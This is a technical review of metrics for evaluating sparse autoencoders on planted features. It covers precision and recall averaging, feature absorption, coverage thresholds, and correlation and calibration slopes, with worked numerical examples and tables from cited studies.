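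Weighting recall by frequency can hide failures on rare features. Suppose one feature is present in 4,000 of 10,000 samples and its latent catches 3,800 of them, while another is present in five and its latent catches one. Their recalls are 0.95 and 0.20, and the unweighted average is 0.58. Pooling the samples gives 3,801 / 4,005, or 0.95, so the rare feature barely affects the score.

Dead latents, which never fire, raise a similar problem. A dead latent has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because there are no firings to divide by. Leaving dead latents out of the average can change which SAE looks best. In the wide setting of Vafaii and colleagues, a Matryoshka SAE had an average F1 of 0.55 and Matching Pursuit had 0.78, but about 5,200 of the Matryoshka SAE's 16,384 latents were dead, compared with two for Matching Pursuit. Averaging only over features whose matched latent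 was alive would raise the Matryoshka SAE to about 0.80 and leave Matching Pursuit at 0.78. The 0.55 average is fairer for choosing between SAEs, because an SAE cannot detect a feature whose matched latent is dead.

Average cosine similarities have the same ambiguity. Korznikov and colleagues ran four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench with the settings from their own experiments, then averaged each planted feature's best cosine similarity. The Matryoshka SAE had the lowest average.

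Calculating F1 from published averages of precision and recall is also unsafe. If one latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse, each has an F1 of 0.18. But their precision and recall both average 0.55, which would give an F1 of 0.55.

### Feature absorption

When features are hierarchical, a latent with the right direction can miss many of its feature's occurrences. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this feature absorption and reproduces it with four planted features and four latents. One feature was present in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features could appear only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on samples that contained both. The rarer feature's latent represented both features in those samples, and its decoder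 direction became a mixture of the two.

An example with similar frequencies shows why training favours this. Let a parent feature with direction u be present in 2,500 of 10,000 samples, and let its child, with direction v at right angles to u, be present in 500 of those 2,500. Both have a size of 1. An SAE that fires the parent's latent on all 2,500 samples and the child's on 500 has an L0 of 0.30. An SAE with absorption fires the parent's latent on the 2,000 samples without the child, and uses a single latent pointing along u + v for the other 500. Its reconstruction is just as exact, but its L0 is only 0.25, so a penalty on active latents makes it the better solution. It scores as follows:

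| | Cosine with its feature | Precision | Firing recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Child's latent | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a cosine threshold of 0.8, feature recall would count the parent as found and the child as missed. But the child's latent detects the child perfectly, while the parent's latent misses one in five of the samples that contain the parent. Its firing recall falls further as children take over more of those samples. If children accounted for 90% of the parent's occurrences, the parent's latent would have a firing recall of 0.10, and its cosine would still be 1.00.

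The matching rule can also attribute the error to the wrong latent. In this example, the child's latent is equally close to both features, so a small change in their sizes could make the parent its closest match. It would then detect the parent with a precision of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.20.

About 25 of the 4,096 most common features are present per sample, yet some SAEs have a better F1 at an L0 of 20 than at 25. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption. An SAE that uses one latent for both a parent feature and its child needs fewer firings, so at an L0 of 25 the extra firings would be false alarms.

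Matryoshka SAEs counter absorption by making the smaller groups of latents reconstruct the input on their own. If the parent's latent is in an early group and the child's is not, the early group needs the parent's latent to fire whether or not the child is present. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found on a small planted hierarchy that the parent's latent stopped firing in an ordinary SAE when its children were present, but kept firing in the Matryoshka SAE. The ordinary SAE's parent and child latents also had similar decoder directions, as in the example above, where their cosine is 0.71. Reduced absorption may explain why the Matryoshka SAE has the best F1 in the SynthSAEBench table and is the only one whose F1 clearly improves between an L0 of 20 and 25.

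Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses "absorption" for a different failure, in which a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction and the latents for individual children disappear. In Zhang's model, k children are present at once, each with a distinctive part of size α. Giving each child its own latent adds kλ to the loss, where λ is the penalty per active latent. One shared latent adds λ plus a reconstruction error of kα², which is less than kλ when λ exceeds α²k / (k − 1). The collapse lowers firing recall for the children but not for the parent. When only one child is present at a time, sharing a latent never lowers the loss, so this trade-off would not produce the collapse in SynthSAEBench, where siblings exclude each other.

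Missing latents can also cause the reverse of absorption, in which a latent fires on exactly the right samples but has the wrong direction. The SAE in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* had an F1 of 0.97 but an MCC of only 0.84. A decoder with 4,096 latents, trained on the true activations so that every firing was correct, still reached an MCC of only about 0.87. This is probably because the decoder compensates for features that have no latent. Suppose a parent has a latent but its four children have none, and the parent always appears with one child, which is equally likely to be any of the four and has the same size as the parent. The decoder direction that minimizes reconstruction error is the average of the vectors on which the latent fires, which is the parent's direction plus a quarter of each child's. If the five directions are at right angles, the cosine between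 this average and the parent's direction is 0.89.

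## What does a coverage threshold count, and what does it hide?

Coverage is the share of targets whose individual score reaches a set threshold, or bar. The targets can be planted features, directions or input channels, and the score can be a cosine, a recall or anything else that a researcher measures one target at a time. With T targets and a bar of t,

coverage(t) = (number of targets with a score of at least t) / T

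Feature recall is coverage with cosine similarity as the score. *ℓ₁-K-SVD* (2014) calls it the "atom detection rate", and *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) calls it the "feature recovery rate".

An average can be high even when a few targets score badly, so coverage is useful to someone who needs every target to score well. But coverage turns a graded score into a pass or a fail, and the result can depend heavily on the threshold.

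### Two-sided coverage

Directional recall is the share of planted shifts in one direction that a detector flags at a fixed false positive rate, for example 1% of normal samples. Each target has two recalls, one for upward shifts and one for downward shifts, because an operator needs to know whether a reading such as pressure is too high or too low. Two-sided coverage uses the lower of the two, so a target with recalls of 1 and 0.5 scores 0.5.

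Suppose a researcher tests two methods on four targets:

| Target | Method A (up, down) | Method B (up, down) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| Mean recall | 0.885 | 0.81 |
| Two-sided coverage at 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Method A catches more shifts overall but has half of Method B's coverage. B may still be the better choice for someone who has to monitor all four targets, because it isn't weak on any of them. However, its lead in coverage depends on the threshold. At 0.82, B's coverage falls to zero while A's stays at 0.50.

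Coverage also treats A's two failures alike. On target 3, A is only 0.02 worse than B, but on target 4 it misses half of all downward shifts.

### Sampling error near the bar

Measured recall is an estimate of the true recall r, with a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n) when the researcher tests n shifted samples. With r = 0.8 and n = 50, the standard error is about 0.06, so the measured recall of a target with a true recall of 0.81 will often fall below a threshold of 0.8.

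Sampling error is enough to reverse the ranking in the example. If each recall is measured on 50 samples, a target passes when the detector flags at least 40 upward and 40 downward shifts. A detector with a true recall of 0.81 in each direction flags at least 40 shifts in one direction about 65% of the time, and in both about 43% of the time. Method B's measured coverage would therefore average 0.43 instead of 1.00. Method A's would average 0.57, because target 3 sometimes passes by luck. With 5,000 samples per recall, the averages would be 0.93 for B and 0.50 for A.

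Using the lower of two noisy recalls also biases the score downwards. When both true recalls are 0.81, the lower of two estimates, each from 50 samples, averages about 0.78. Even rounding differences between two builds of the same software can change whether a target right at the threshold passes.

### A directional detection test

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses two-sided coverage to test its signed SAE as an anomaly detector. The data imitate an array of 1,024 sensor channels, and the SAE trains only on normal samples, which are random noise. It has fewer latents than there are channels. The detector works in four steps:

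1. It computes each latent's gate signal, the number that decides whether the latent fires and with which sign. It then rescales the signal so that normal samples have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. It measures how far each signal lies above a high threshold or below a low one, such as the levels that 1% of normal samples cross.
3. It pools these excesses across latents into one score for upward shifts and one for downward shifts.
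4. It sets an alarm level for each score that 1% of normal samples exceed.

The researchers then shifted new samples up or down along a target direction and measured how often the correct alarm went off. They counted the direction as covered if this recall was at least 0.8 for both upward and downward shifts.

They first shifted single channels. Every model had a recall of 1–2%, barely above the false positive rate, and zero coverage at every width from 32 to 512 latents. Giving the channels slightly different variances made the latents line up better with individual channels, but recall stayed near 1% and coverage at zero. The paper suggests that independent channels leave no shared structure for a narrow SAE to use. If each channel needs its own latent, 512 latents could cover at most half of the 1,024 channels.

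The favorable result comes from a different set of targets. The researchers trained a reference model, also a signed SAE, on the same normal data and took 128 directions from it, choosing the latents whose gate signals varied most. They scaled each shift to move the reference latent's signal by about the same amount. The table gives the signed SAE's results, averaged over 16 random seeds in the first five rows:

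| Target directions | Latents | Pooling | Recall (up, down) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 128 | Largest excess | 0.999, 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Reference model | 256 | Largest excess | 0.998, 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Reference model | 512 | Largest excess | 0.998, 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Reference model | 512 | Sum of the four largest | 0.971, 0.970 | 1.00 |
| Reference model, shifts not rescaled | 512 | Sum over all latents | About 0.67 | Near 0 |
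| Random or principal-component | All widths | – | 0.01–0.02 | 0 |

Coverage hides large differences at both ends of this table. With 512 latents, pooling the four largest excesses misses more than ten times as many shifts as using only the largest, but coverage is 1.00 either way. The earlier version that summed over all latents caught about two thirds of the shifts, while the detector caught almost none for the random directions, but coverage was close to zero in both cases.

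Summing over all latents adds noise from latents unrelated to the shift. If each latent's threshold is its 99th percentile, about five of 512 latents exceed theirs on an ordinary sample, which raises the alarm level. The earlier version also lacked the rescaled shifts, so we can't attribute its poor result to pooling alone.

### Targets taken from the method under test

The last row of the table is a control. The researchers repeated the test on isotropic data (noise with the same spread in every direction) and replaced the reference directions with either random directions at right angles to each other or the data's principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Every model then had 1–2% recall and zero coverage, even when the ordinary SAEs had twice as many latents.

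No method could have learned those directions. Isotropic data have the same distribution after any rotation, so nothing in the normal samples distinguishes the directions that the researchers later shift. The principal components are no better as targets, because on isotropic data sampling noise alone determines their directions.

A rough calculation gives a recall within the reported range. If the signals of 512 latents are independent and normally distributed, keeping false alarms at 1% overall requires an alarm level of about 4.1 standard deviations for the largest signal. To be caught 99.8% of the time, a shift must then move the right latent's signal by about seven standard deviations. A shift of the same size along a random direction in 1,024 dimensions has a cosine of about 1/32 with a typical latent, so it moves that latent's signal by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The expected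 recall is then 1.5%.

The control also changes what the near-perfect recall means. Nothing in isotropic data would lead two SAEs with different random starting weights to learn the same directions. The recall therefore suggests that the tested SAE shared its directions with the reference model, because they were either the same network or started from the same weights. The test shows that one signed latent can detect positive and negative shifts along a direction the SAE already has, without too many false alarms from other latents, but it can't show that the SAE finds directions planted independently of it.

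The comparison with ordinary SAEs is even weaker. They scored near chance on the reference directions, which the paper attributes partly to their latents being unable to go negative. But an ordinary SAE with a latent along a target direction should still detect upward shifts, so its mean recall would be about 0.5 and its coverage zero. A recall near 1% for both upward and downward shifts suggests that these SAEs had no latents along the targets. The control shows that signed SAEs have the same problem with directions that aren't their own.

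A fairer test would plant the directions in the training data, so that any method had a chance to learn them. The same paper does this in a separate experiment on calibration, which plants 128 axes with sparse signed coefficients in 512 dimensions. Another option is to take targets from each method and test every method on all of them.

### Bars for matching directions

Researchers also disagree about how high a cosine should count as recovery. The strictest common bar comes from dictionary learning, an older field that, like work on SAEs, tries to recover the directions from which data were built. The first tests of K-SVD, a well-known algorithm published in 2006, planted 50 directions in 20 dimensions and counted one as recovered if its closest learned direction had an absolute cosine above 0.99. *ℓ₁-K-SVD* kept both the problem size and the bar. Recent work on SAEs uses lower bars:

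| Bar | Largest angle | Possible response to an unrelated feature | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 14% | *ℓ₁-K-SVD* |
| 0.95 | 18° | 33% | The phase-diagram study below |
| 0.90 | 26° | 48% | Bal; *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* |
| 0.80 | 37° | 75% | Korznikov and colleagues |

The choice of bar matters because a latent that only just passes can also respond to the wrong feature. The third column shows how large that response can be, as a percentage of the response to the right feature. It assumes that the latent measures how far each sample extends along its own direction, and that the rest of this direction points at another planted feature at right angles to the first. At a bar of 0.80, the figure is 75%, so a strong instance of the wrong feature could easily look like a weak instance of the right one. Because the chance level also varies with the number of dimensions,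 counts at different bars, or at the same bar in different dimensions, are not comparable.

A strict threshold can also hide near misses. In one experiment in *Dictionary learning* (2018), the algorithm overestimated the number of planted directions by half and recovered only about half of them at a threshold of 0.99. Almost all of the rest had a match above 0.98, so a threshold of 0.98 would have counted nearly all the planted directions as recovered.

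### The phase-diagram study

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, shows how much a coverage threshold can leave out. The phase diagram maps each combination of settings to the outcome that training reaches. Plascencia planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and grouped them into pairs. In some pairs, the second feature could appear only when the first did. Plascencia then trained L1 SAEs at ten settings, with 20 random starting points each, and expected them either to recover the planted features or to merge the paired ones.

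Neither happened in any of the 200 runs. Full recovery required every feature to have its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. On average, between 0% and 3.6% of features met this standard, depending on the setting. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the share of SAE latents active per sample was 10 to 28 times the share of planted features present. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

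These are the results for the six settings in which half of the pairs were dependent:

| Sparsity penalty | Latents | Median best cosine | Features at 0.90 or above | Features matched at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.0003 | 256 | 0.51 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
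| 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The SAEs with 256 latents learned more than the last column suggests. Their median best cosines are above the 0.34 or so that 256 random latents in 64 dimensions would give. With a penalty of 0.003, the median was 0.73, so a threshold of 0.70 would count more than half of the features in an average run, while a threshold of 0.95 counts about one in 200.

The ranking of the settings also depends on which score is used. The SAEs with 512 latents have a slightly lower median than the best ones with 256, but about seven times as many matches at 0.95. A penalty of 0.01 gives a higher median than one of 0.0003, yet none of its features reach 0.90.

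However, the main negative result doesn't depend on choosing 0.95. The median best cosine was no higher than about 0.73 at any setting, so at least half of the features would miss any threshold above that in an average run. When Plascencia doubled the number of updates for the best setting with 256 latents, the median rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. About 23 features still reached 0.90, and about one reached 0.95. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure, covering all 165 combinations of settings in the original plan, also produced no full recoveries.

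### Which targets pass

Coverage is an unweighted average over features, so it doesn't show whether the common ones or the rare ones pass. Korznikov and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment in which features differed in frequency, from about one sample in 300,000 to one in 16. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

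Under the frequency distribution in that experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The TopK SAE could therefore reconstruct typical activations well enough but fail to find a rare feature linked to dangerous behavior. Plotting each feature's score against its frequency, as Korznikov and colleagues did, shows this difference between common and rare features.

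### Reporting the whole curve

A researcher who has computed coverage at one bar already has every target's score, so reporting coverage at all bars costs nothing extra. For the two methods in the first example, the results would be:

| Bar | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Coverage can be plotted as a curve that falls as the bar rises. If one method's curve is never below the other's, that method is at least as good at every bar. If the curves cross, as they do here between 0.80 and 0.90, the ranking depends on the bar. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the curve equals the average score. The average two-sided recall is 0.82 for A and 0.81 for B, so the areas are almost equal even though the curves look very different.

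An average score close to the threshold gives little information about coverage. If the average is m, coverage at threshold t can be as low as (m − t)/(1 − t). For method A, with m = 0.8225 and t = 0.8, coverage could be as low as about 0.11 or as high as 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the average matched cosine, but many mediocre matches can produce the same average as a mixture of excellent and poor ones.

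Some researchers already report results at more than one threshold. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* plots the full distribution of two-sided recall for its widest SAE, and Plascencia counts features at both 0.90 and 0.95. *Sparse representation of signals with the K-SVD algorithm*, a blog post about implementing K-SVD, gives a count for any tolerance instead of using the fixed 0.99 threshold.

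A single threshold is justified when the intended use sets it. If a factory requires alarms that catch 80% of pressure faults in both directions, coverage at 0.8 is the right number, as long as the researcher tests enough samples to tell 0.78 from 0.82. A single threshold is also enough when few targets score near it, because moving it slightly would hardly change the count. Otherwise, the researcher should at least fix the threshold before seeing the results, as Plascencia did, and show how the count changes at neighboring values.

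A threshold that decides which targets enter a later calculation needs the same care. The calibration experiment in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* matches a latent to an axis only if their absolute cosine is at least 0.9. An average over the matched axes excludes the others, so a method could look well calibrated because its worst axes were left unmatched. Reporting coverage next to the average shows how many axes the average includes.

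## What does correlation with the true coefficients show, and what does it miss?

A latent can have the right direction and fire on the right samples but still give activations of the wrong size. Correlation measures how closely the activations rise and fall with the true coefficients, which matters for ranking samples by how strongly a feature is present. Comparing the strengths of two features, or setting an alarm at a fixed strength, also requires activations on the right scale, which the calibration slope measures.

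### The estimated coefficient

A latent with value z and decoder direction d adds the vector zd to the reconstruction. The estimated coefficient ĉ is the part of this contribution that lies along the planted direction u. If d and u both have length 1,

ĉ = u · (zd) = z cos(d, u)

A latent with a value of 2 and a cosine of 0.9 with u gives an estimate of 1.8. A latent along −u gives a negative estimate, so the sign needs no separate treatment. If an ordinary SAE covers an axis with two latents, one near u and one near −u, their contributions sum to roughly the first value minus the second.

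The estimate leaves out all unmatched latents. If an SAE splits a feature among three latents, the matched one gives an estimate that is too low, even if the three together reproduce the feature exactly. Projecting the whole reconstruction onto u would include the other two, but would also pick up unrelated features whose directions overlap with u.

### Correlation and the calibration slope

The Pearson correlation between the true coefficients c and the estimates ĉ is

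r = E[(c − mean of c)(ĉ − mean of ĉ)] / (s_c s_ĉ)

where E is the average over samples and s_c and s_ĉ are the two standard deviations. Averaging r over matched pairs gives the activation-based MCC. Adding a constant to every estimate, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves r unchanged. This is deliberate: as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put it, an MCC of 1 means that a method has recovered the coefficients up to their order and scale.

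The calibration slope is the factor γ that makes γĉ fit c best, in the sense of minimizing E[(γĉ − c)²]. Setting the derivative to zero gives

γ = E[ĉc] / E[ĉ²]

A slope above 1 means the estimates are too small overall. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* computes one slope, γ₊, from samples with a positive true coefficient and another, γ₋, from samples with a negative one.

Suppose the true coefficients on three samples are 1, 2 and 3, and the estimates are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The correlation is exactly 1, even though every estimate is too small. Regressing the true coefficients on the estimates without an intercept does show a difference in size, with a slope of (0.5 + 3 + 7.5) / (0.25 + 2.25 + 6.25), or about 1.26.

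Suppose the true coefficients are −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and the estimate is −1 for every negative coefficient and +1 for every positive one. The correlation is 12 / √(28 × 6) = 0.93, although the estimates don't distinguish large coefficients from small ones of the same sign. All of the correlation comes from the difference between the negative and positive groups. Among the positive coefficients alone, the estimate never varies, so the correlation is undefined.

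Pooling both signs can even hide a latent whose estimates are all zero for one sign. With the same six coefficients, the estimates 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.94 with the truth. The pooled slope is exactly 1, because a zero estimate adds nothing to either average in the formula. The problem is visible when γ₋ is computed separately, because the result is 0/0.

### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every size, like the 0.5 in the first example. Suppose one latent has to reproduce a coefficient c, and the penalty is λ per unit of its value z. Training then minimizes ½(z − c)² + λz. The minimum is at z = c − λ, or at zero if c is smaller than λ. This reduction in size is called shrinkage.

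The penalty subtracts the same amount from the size of every coefficient, so multiplying by a single factor cannot undo it. Multiplying the estimates in the first example by 1.26 gives 0.63, 1.89 and 3.14, which leaves the smallest too low and makes the largest too high. The slope also depends on how large the feature's coefficients usually are. If the true coefficients were 2, 4 and 6, the same subtraction of 0.5 would give a slope of 1.12.

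Shrinkage can account for most of an SAE's error. In Bal's test, readjusting the values of an L1 SAE's active latents closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. Uncorrected values from an L1 SAE are therefore a poor basis for a fixed alarm threshold.

Researchers can also measure shrinkage without planted features, by finding the single factor that best rescales the whole reconstruction. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines this factor, γ, as the number to divide the reconstruction by, so shrinkage gives a γ below 1. In its tests, γ fell further below 1 as the L1 penalty increased. Using the same definition, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports a γ of about 0.98 for SAEs trained on a chess-playing model and 0.80 for SAEs trained on an Othello-playing one. The corresponding slopes, 1/γ, are about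 1.02 and 1.25. A single factor can't show which latents shrink.

Random error in the estimates has the opposite effect on the slope, because it increases E[ĉ²] but not E[ĉc]. In the first example, adding unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.87 to the shrunken estimates would bring the slope back to 1. A slope of 1 is therefore good evidence that the estimates have the correct sizes only when the correlation is also high.

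### Accurate directions with inaccurate coefficients

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured directions and coefficients separately on planted data. They planted between 3,072 and 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 features present per sample, and gave each SAE as many latents as there were features. They then kept each trained decoder fixed and replaced the encoder with a search for the best coefficients on each sample. These are the results when all features were equally common:

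| SAE | Planted features | Matched cosine | Correlation, encoder | Correlation, search | Variance explained, encoder | Variance explained, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 66% | 89% |
| L1 | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 27% | 25% |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 81% | 92% |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 40% | 43% |

With 3,072 features, both SAEs had nearly perfect directions but clearly imperfect coefficients. Overlap between features is a likelier cause than uniform shrinkage, which hardly changes a correlation. An encoder that computes all the latents in one pass picks up parts of other features, whereas the search can weigh the latents against each other. The L1 and TopK encoders have similar correlations, but the L1 SAE explains much less of the variance, as shrinkage would cause.

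Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that replacing an SAE's encoder with a search on each sample barely helps. This seems to conflict with the result above, but the decoder directions in their experiments were far from the planted ones. The bottom row of the table also shows that a better search helps little when the directions are wrong. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the search with the true directions, the correlation was at least 0.95 even with 10,000 planted features.

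### All samples or only active ones

A researcher can compute the correlation over all samples or only over those in which the feature is present. Suppose a feature is present in 60 of 1,200 samples, with a coefficient of 1, 2 or 3 in 20 samples each. Four imperfect latents would score as follows:

| Latent | Correlation, all samples | Correlation, active samples | Slope, active samples |
|---|---|---|---|
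| Correct sizes, but also fires with value 2 on 120 samples without the feature | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fires on the right 60 samples, always with value 2 | 0.92 | Undefined | 1.00 |
| Fires on the right 60 samples, each value 0.5 too low | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Correct sizes, but misses half the samples of each size | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

A correlation computed only over samples where the feature is active leaves out every false firing. The first latent's correlation over these samples is perfect, even though two thirds of its firings are false. This correlation therefore needs to be reported with a precision score. The antipodal-pair test in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* also computes correlation over active samples only.

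Including all samples creates a different problem, because most of the true coefficients are then zero. The second latent detects the feature perfectly and gives no information about its size, yet it has a correlation of 0.92. For a rare feature, the correlation of such an on/off latent is about

r ≈ 1 / √(1 + v²)

where v is the standard deviation of the feature's sizes divided by their mean. If the sizes vary little, a correlation above 0.9 shows only that the latent fires at the right times. With exponentially distributed sizes, for which v = 1, the same kind of latent gets 0.71.

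The slope is 1 for three of the four latents, including the one that misses half of the feature's occurrences. A missed sample has an estimate of zero, so it drops out of both averages. The slope measures the scale of a latent's estimates when it fires, so firing recall is also needed to show how often the latent misses the feature.

### Heavy tails and rank correlation

Pearson correlation depends heavily on extreme values. Suppose the true coefficients on four samples are 1, 2, 1 and 2, and the estimates are 1, 1, 2 and 2. The correlation is zero. Adding one sample where both numbers are 20 raises it to 0.996. In planted data, a few sizes are often much larger than the rest. Choi and colleagues, for example, draw theirs from a log-normal distribution.

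The usual alternative is Spearman's correlation, which replaces each value with its rank. It is 0.56 in the same example. *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (2024) recommends Spearman's for data with heavy tails or outliers, after finding that it varied less from sample to sample than Pearson's in surveys with heavy-tailed answers.

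But that advice can mislead when features are sparse. If a feature is present in 5% of samples, the zeros share one tied rank and all the nonzero sizes fall in the top 5% of ranks. Differences in size then hardly affect the result, so a latent that fires at the right times with a constant value has a Spearman correlation above 0.999 with the true coefficients. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* shows a similar effect in simulations. One distant outlier barely changed Spearman's correlation between two unrelated variables, but 100 of them inflated it almost as much as Pearson's. A sparse feature's active samples resemble a large group of outliers because most of the other values are zero.

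Definitions of Spearman's correlation also treat ties differently. The common version averages tied ranks and gives 1 for perfect agreement. The version in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (2025) compares pairs of samples and gives no credit for ties, so its maximum is below 1. By its formula, two identical variables that are zero 95% of the time have a correlation of only 0.14. The paper also gives a correlation for only the samples in which both values are positive. For planted features, this measures size only where the latent has correctly fired. It avoids the problem with zeros but leaves out both missed samples and false firings.

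### Choosing the best of many latents

Keeping the latent with the highest correlation inflates the score through chance matches, as it does with cosines. Joshi and colleagues found that random values had an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many learned variables as samples. They consider MCC unreliable once there is more than about one variable for every ten samples.

For a sparse feature, the relevant number of samples can be much smaller than the size of the test set. With 20,000 test samples, a feature present in 5% of them has 1,000 active samples, and the best of 4,096 unrelated latents would have a correlation of about 0.13 over those. A feature present in 0.05% has only ten active samples, and the best unrelated latent would reach about 0.9. (This treats the latents' values as normally distributed. Real latents are mostly zero, so the exact levels would differ.)

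The simplest remedy is to choose the latent without using the test correlations, either by its decoder direction or by using a separate set of samples. How the latent is chosen matters less with enough data. Choi and colleagues matched latents between SAEs trained on the same image model, first by decoder direction and then by which of 50,000 images activated them. Switching between the two methods changed the average correlation by no more than about 0.02 for any type of SAE.

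More samples do not help when the planted features are correlated. If two features usually appear together and have similar sizes, a latent that responds to their sum will correlate strongly with each. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of an encoder that mixes all the features approaches 1 as the correlation between the features approaches 1.

### A calibration test with signed axes

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses slopes to test whether one latent can give correct sizes on both sides of an axis. For this test, called Protocol A, Wieciech and colleagues planted 128 random axes in 512 dimensions. Each axis was active in 5% of samples and had a positive coefficient in 70% of those.

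The sizes of positive coefficients followed a log-normal distribution with an average of 1.13, and the sizes of negative coefficients followed an exponential distribution with an average of 0.67. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every dimension, then trained each SAE on 200,000 samples and tested it on 20,000.

They compared these types of SAE:

- The plain SAE has non-negative latents and an L1 penalty.
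- The gated SAE also has non-negative latents, but one part of each latent decides whether it fires and another sets its value. The penalty applies only to the first part, so it doesn't shrink the value.
- The soft-threshold SAE has signed latents, but moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount.
- The signed gated SAE, the paper's own method, combines signed latents with the gated design. The researchers also tried a version with tied scales, which uses the same scaling factor for positive and negative values.

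The researchers matched latents to axes at a minimum cosine of 0.9, with up to two latents per axis for non-negative SAEs. The results are averages over 16 random seeds, or eight for the soft-threshold SAE, at one penalty strength:

| SAE | Latents | L0 | Squared error | γ₊ | γ₋ | Average distance of slopes from 1 (γ₊, γ₋) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 128 | 6.6 | 0.0180 | 0.773 | −1.554 | 0.504, 2.558 |
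| Plain | 256 | 7.1 | 0.0173 | 0.889 | −2.087 | 0.426, 3.089 |
| Gated | 128 | 9.4 | 0.0130 | 0.588 | −0.051 | 0.440, 1.051 |
| Gated | 256 | 9.2 | 0.0100 | 1.017 | 1.037 | 0.050, 0.070 |
| Soft-threshold | 128 | 8.8 | 0.0111 | 1.243 | 1.256 | 0.243, 0.256 |
| Signed gated | 128 | 9.2 | 0.0100 | 1.039 | 1.055 | 0.039, 0.055 |
| Signed gated, tied scales | 128 | 9.2 | 0.0100 | 1.042 | 1.041 | 0.042, 0.041 |

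The noise has a variance of 0.01 per dimension, so an error of 0.0100 is about as low as an SAE can get without reproducing the noise. The signed gated SAE reaches this with 128 latents, while the ordinary gated SAE needs 256.

With 128 non-negative latents for 128 axes, the gated SAE has only one latent per axis, so it can represent either the positive or the negative coefficients on each axis, but not both. Representing the positive ones reduces the error more, because they are both more common and larger. They contribute about 4.3 times as much to the squared length of the signal as the negative ones. An SAE that reproduced all the positive coefficients and none of the negative ones would have an error about 0.0033 above the noise. The 128-latent gated SAE's error is 0.0030 above the noise, which suggests that it did almost exactly that. With 256 latents, it can represent both signs, and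 both slopes are close to 1.

The plain SAE's γ₋ shows how unstable a slope becomes when the estimates are near zero. Suppose the true coefficients are −1, −2 and −3, and a latent meant for the positive side outputs zero on the first two samples and wrongly outputs 0.1 on the third. The slope is −0.3 / 0.01 = −30. If the false value were 0.5, the slope would be −6, which looks better although the error is larger. Across seeds, the plain SAE's γ₋ has a standard deviation of 1.2 with 128 latents and 1.6 with 256. The size of γ₋ shows little except that the negative side has failed. The researchers therefore also computed squared error, correlation and R² for each side, and report that these support the same conclusions. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* found the same instability in whole-reconstruction factors when almost no latents were active.

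The trained soft-threshold SAE's estimates correlate strongly with the true coefficients, but they are too small in size for both positive and negative coefficients. As a rough check, subtracting 0.32 from the size of every coefficient would give slopes of about 1.25 for positive coefficients and 1.24 for negative ones. It would also add 0.0012 to the squared error, close to the observed gap of 0.0011. The subtraction would reduce to zero the 38% of negative coefficients that are smaller than 0.32 in size, but these misses would not affect the slope.

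Average slopes can also hide errors that cancel. The wide gated SAE's average γ₊ of 1.017 is closer to 1 than the signed gated SAE's 1.039, but its individual slopes are further from 1 on average (0.050 compared with 0.039). Some of the wide SAE's slopes must therefore be above 1 and others below it, whereas the signed SAE's are nearly all slightly above. The narrow gated SAE's average γ₊ of 0.588 could mean that its estimates are too large on every axis, or that just over half its axes have slopes near 1 and the rest have slopes near 0.

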